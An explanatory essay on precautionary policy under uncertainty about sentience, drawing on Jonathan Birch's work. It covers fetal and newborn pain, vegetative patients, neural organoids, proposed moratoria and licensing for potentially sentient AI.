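Kate Bainbridge's doctors believed she was in a vegetative state. In 1994, an influential task force concluded that patients in this state could not feel pain, because pain depended on parts of the cortex that were inactive in them. Adrian Owen's research group later scanned the brains of some of these patients while asking them yes-or-no questions. Patients were told to imagine playing tennis to answer yes and finding their way around the house to answer no. Some produced the same patterns of brain activity as healthy volunteers. This removes any basis for treating all such patients as unconscious, though it doesn't show that every one of them is conscious. In a 2024 interview with the careers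 charity 80,000 Hours, Birch said clinical practice was changing, but slowly.

Experts on fetal pain have moved in the same direction. Stuart Derbyshire rejected the idea of fetal pain in the 1990s, and he belonged to a working group of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists that concluded in 2010 that a fetus can't feel pain before 24 weeks. In 2020, he and John Bockmann argued that a fetus might feel pain as early as 12 weeks. They cited studies suggesting that the areas of cortex long associated with pain are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They also cited evidence that the subplate, a precursor of the cortex, already performs some of the cortex's functions. That evidence is indirect because it came from a study of hearing in ferrets.

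Birch thinks the case for caution was already strong enough in 2010, because other scientists had given serious reasons to think the midbrain alone could support sentience. The working group had concluded that pain was impossible before the cortex was functioning, because most neuroscientists considered the cortex necessary. But a majority view can be wrong, so it doesn't justify ignoring a credible minority. Birch classes fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester and wants this line to follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate. He treats the question of when abortion is permissible as separate. The line is most clearly useful in fetal surgery, where doctors can usually inject pain relief directly into the fetus.

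Under Birch's rule, one credible estimate can justify considering precautions from an earlier date, but moving to a later date requires scientists to discredit every estimate that supports the earlier one. This is reasonable for deciding when to consider precautions, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which ones to keep, because a safeguard can turn out to be useless or harmful even if the evidence of sentience hasn't changed.

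Sometimes the evidence supports a looser rule from the start. British law forbids research on human embryos beyond 14 days, long before Birch thinks they become sentience candidates. He argues that a much later limit would be proportionate if the only aim were to avoid experimenting on beings that might be sentient. Many people support the present limit for other reasons, so evidence about sentience alone can't settle whether to change it.

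A review doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider the new evidence. In 2022, the Royal College convened another working group, which included Derbyshire. The group reported that pain before 28 weeks was unlikely and did not cite his 2020 article. To guard against this, a reviewing body could be required to list the important findings since its last decision and explain why each one does or doesn't change its advice.

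### When to do research first

Investigation priorities need research before safeguards, because nobody yet knows enough to choose a safeguard that would help. Deciding what to do is harder when a safeguard seems plausible but may not help.

In an invented example, a safeguard for farmed crickets costs £500,000 a year. It is worth £2 million a year if it relieves suffering and nothing if it doesn't. A one-year study costing £300,000 would settle which is true. Over ten years, the expected net benefits are:

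| Plan | If there is a 30% chance that it works | If there is a 20% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the safeguard without a study | £1 million | A loss of £1 million |
| Do the study first, then adopt the safeguard if it works | £3.75 million | £2.4 million |
| Adopt it now, do the study, and drop it if it fails | £3.85 million | £2.3 million |

The study is well worth its cost in both cases. During the year it takes, the farm should use the safeguard if the chance of success is 30%, because the safeguard's expected benefit then exceeds its cost. If the chance is 20%, the farm should wait for the results.

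The example assumes that the farm can drop the safeguard without losing money. If the farm had to rebuild its sheds first, there would be more reason to wait for the results. There is less reason to wait if the industry is expanding quickly, because new farms may be hard to close or convert later. Any delay also needs a deadline, because Birch's second principle rules out indefinite delay and a company could otherwise keep calling for more research to avoid a rule it dislikes.

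### Pain relief for newborns

In 1985, Jill Lawson's premature son Jeffrey had hours of surgery to repair a heart defect. The anaesthetist gave him a drug that paralysed him, but no anaesthetic or pain relief. He died five weeks later. When Lawson asked why he had received no anaesthetic, the anaesthetist replied that Jeffrey had been too sick to tolerate powerful anaesthetics, and that nobody had ever demonstrated to her that premature babies feel pain.

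This was common practice. Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, cite a 1980s report on babies having surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes after birth. In 77% of cases, doctors used muscle relaxants either alone or with only nitrous oxide (laughing gas), a weak anaesthetic.

K. J. S. Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and his colleagues began testing whether more anaesthesia would help. Yuki and colleagues describe three of the trials:

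| Patients | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 premature babies having the ductus closed | Nitrous oxide with or without fentanyl, a strong opioid | Babies given fentanyl needed less help with breathing afterwards and had fewer circulatory and metabolic complications. In the others, stress hormones stayed high for up to 24 hours. |
| 36 newborns having other surgery, not on the heart | Nitrous oxide with or without halothane, an anaesthetic gas | Babies given halothane had lower peaks of stress hormones. The others had more complications, including stomach bleeding and irregular heartbeats. |
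| Newborns having heart surgery | Light anaesthesia with halothane and morphine, or high doses of an opioid followed by a 24-hour infusion | Babies under deeper anaesthesia had weaker stress responses, fewer serious infections and fewer deaths. |

The trials measured hormones and complications, not experience. Anand and Paul Hickey wrote in 1987 that none of the data they had reviewed showed whether babies felt anything. But someone who doubted that newborns were conscious could have changed practice without giving up that doubt, because the trials undermined the argument about safety. Doctors had weighed uncertain pain against the known dangers of anaesthetics, but had given too little weight to the danger of operating on a baby whose body was under extreme stress. The early trials were small, but their results agreed, and they tested the claim that the old practice relied on.

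In 1987, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Society of Anesthesiology jointly recommended anaesthesia and pain relief for newborns without waiting for proof of conscious pain. They called these treatments "relatively safe". Birch agrees with the childhood pain expert Patrick McGrath that Anand's trials might not have been enough to change practice without Lawson's public campaign. Early press reports attacked Anand as if he had withheld anaesthesia that babies would otherwise have received. In a regular review, reviewers could have asked hospitals for evidence that their practice was safe, so that change did not depend on a bereaved mother's campaign.

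Doctors then had to work out how much anaesthesia was enough. In a study described by Yuki and colleagues, Duncan and colleagues gave 40 infants and young children one of five fentanyl doses, ranging from 2 to 150 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, during heart surgery. Stress hormones rose significantly at the lowest dose, but 25 to 50 micrograms per kilogram was enough to blunt the response. Judged by stress hormones, higher doses would fail Birch's reasonable necessity test, because they expose a child to more of the drug without an established benefit.

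Evidence from the operating theatre also doesn't justify using the same drug in every setting. Doctors often give fentanyl to premature babies who are on ventilators. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* describes the only multicentre randomised trial of continuous fentanyl for these babies. The drug reduced pain scores during procedures in the first three days but had no effect on the prolonged pain of ventilation. More of the babies who received it were still on a ventilator after a week. A review of 23 trials concluded that opioids probably make little or no difference to how long babies need ventilation or whether they survive.

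Researchers have also asked whether anaesthetics harm the developing brain. The longest follow-up of infants after surgery comes from heart surgery trials in Boston, but according to *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain*, those trials did not examine the effect of anaesthesia separately. The possible harm is a reason to give each drug only at doses and in situations where its benefits justify its risks, not to go back to operating on babies without adequate anaesthesia.

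### Rules for technology that does not exist yet

Hospitals could correct their mistake at the next operation, though too late for the babies already treated. Some mistakes are much harder to reverse. Birch asks readers to imagine going back to the 1950s with the power to stop breeders from creating super-fast-growing chickens and farmers from keeping them in huge sheds. A pause would have been fairly easy then, before an industry depended on the birds.

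Birch fears that AI could take society by surprise in a similar way. Under his run-ahead principle, measures to regulate the development of sentient AI should always go further than present technology alone would justify, because they should also account for "credible future trajectories". He states the principle only for AI, but the same reasoning could apply to neural organoids.

Birch asks for more than is proportionate to the current risk. His principle is easier to defend as a claim about time than as a rejection of proportionality, which its wording can seem to imply. Suppose a law takes four years to pass and enforce, and researchers are likely to create a new sentience candidate in three. If the government waits for the candidate to appear, the candidate will be unprotected for four years instead of the one year it would be if the government started now. The early measure is proportionate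 to a risk that will arise before the government could respond to it.

On this reading, a future risk justifies action now only if waiting would make the response too late, less effective or more expensive. A government that could quickly ban a practice, before anyone had built a business on it, would have much less reason to act early. A measure based on a forecast also needs an early review date, because the technology may not develop as predicted.

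Which precautions are proportionate depends heavily on which futures are credible. Almost anyone can imagine a machine in agony, so being able to imagine a future is too weak a test of its credibility. A better test would require people to describe a route from present research to a sentience candidate and show that scientists have already taken some of the steps.

Organoid research comes close to meeting this test. Birch describes experiments in which organoids developed the precursors of eyes, or connected to a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. Another team grew organoids of cortical tissue for ten months and recorded increasingly complex electrical activity. They trained a statistical model to estimate premature babies' ages from their brain waves, and it also estimated the ages of older organoids better than chance. This doesn't show that the organoids resembled babies'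 brains in most respects. The organoids had no brainstem, and Birch did not consider existing organoids sentience candidates when he finished his book in December 2023. But he can name a specific step that would change his mind, such as connecting an organoid to a living mouse brainstem.

Welfare measures are difficult to design for a being that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can know what will hurt or comfort it. The most useful early measures therefore don't require this knowledge. Governments can fund research, require scientists to report warning signs, and ban risky steps or require permission for them.

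### A narrow ban and a broad one

Under Birch's "brainstem rule", a neural organoid would be a sentience candidate if it developed, or was connected to, a working brainstem that regulated its arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial equivalent of the brainstem would also count. The rule is based on wide agreement that a human brain can't be conscious without a working midbrain, which is at the top of the brainstem. Some scientists think the midbrain is also sufficient, so an organoid that had one would be a realistic candidate. An organoid could also qualify in other ways.

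If researchers create an organoid that is a sentience candidate, Birch thinks a temporary or indefinite ban on making more of that type may be proportionate. He opposes banning all organoid research, because simpler organoids could replace many experiments on animals. He would also consider allowing research on organoids that are sentience candidates under the kind of ethical review that animal experiments receive. It would be inconsistent to forbid an experiment on an organoid that might be sentient if the alternative were to do it on a mouse that is almost certainly sentient.

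Read literally, Birch's proposal would impose the ban only after scientists had created the first such organoid, which is too late to satisfy his own run-ahead principle. Ethical review could solve this problem if scientists needed approval before connecting an organoid to a brainstem. Reviewers could then ask whether a simpler organoid would be enough to answer the same research question.

In *Artificial suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposed a much broader, worldwide AI moratorium. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that he fears an explosion of suffering because developers could copy conscious systems and run them at high speed.

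| | Birch's organoid ban | Metzinger's moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Only types of organoid that are sentience candidates | All research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it |
| When it begins | After researchers create such an organoid | Before anyone creates a conscious system |
| How long it lasts | For a fixed period or indefinitely | Until 2050, with gradual refinement as evidence improves |
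| What people give up | Research on those organoids | Possibly the benefits of much AI research |

The moratorium fits the run-ahead principle better, because it would begin before the harm. Birch mainly objects that nobody knows where to draw its boundaries. Most AI researchers don't believe they are risking artificial consciousness, so a ban on "knowingly" taking the risk wouldn't cover them. He compares them to a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely. Courts can still judge that driver reckless because people understand what makes driving dangerous, but people have no comparable understanding of sentience.

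A ban could instead cover research with a clear route to a sentience candidate, such as copying an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron. It would cover some very simple systems but not the large language models that most of the public debate is about. Extending it to the technology behind those models would cover almost the whole AI industry. By contrast, a ban on certain organoids can be narrow because it can target a physical structure that scientists with rival theories agree is important.

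Metzinger's own theory of suffering could be used to narrow the moratorium. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, he thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a model of itself that makes its states feel like its own, have states that feel bad, and be unable to recognise those states as products of its own modelling. If developers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, the risk would disappear and their research could be exempt. But they would need a trustworthy test. People would also have to accept the theory, and Birch's definition of sentience, for example, does not require a model of oneself.

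*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error and is unsound as formulated. Birch thinks a moratorium deserves public debate and is probably the safest way to remove the risk, but he leans towards a milder measure because the lost benefits could be large.

### Welfare precautions for AI

When Birch finished his book in December 2023, he thought no AI system was yet a sentience candidate, and he classed large language models as investigation priorities. Greater intelligence alone would not change his view. Nor would convincing talk about feelings from a model, because a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing can reproduce what people say about their own feelings.

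He would reconsider if researchers found signs that a model had learned to process information in a way that a serious theory links to consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. At the time, nobody could examine a large model's inner workings well enough to check. Better methods could therefore change a model's classification even if the model stayed the same.

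The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing systems regularly for consciousness during development. Under her proposal, a system would receive the same legal protection as other sentient beings if there were some reason to think it was conscious. Birch replies that nobody has an adequate test, and that equal protection might mean very little in a country where the law doesn't protect laboratory rats.

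He prefers to license companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate, as he would license insect farms. His tentative suggestions for their code of practice are that they should:

- explain how the potential benefits of the work might balance its risks
- submit this explanation to an independent panel
- immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal
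- disclose how many artificial sentience candidates they are creating, and of what type

These measures would help outsiders notice when stronger precautions were needed, though they would not relieve any suffering directly. Birch admits that the licence also has a problem of scope. He thinks the problem is less serious than for a moratorium, because companies included unnecessarily could still do their research while following a code.

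Technology companies tend to resist this kind of openness because they want to keep their methods from competitors. A partial solution comes from UK animal research, where independent members of review panels must keep what they learn confidential. A similar panel for AI could examine a company's plans without revealing them to its rivals, although the company would still have to publish any signs of sentience it found.
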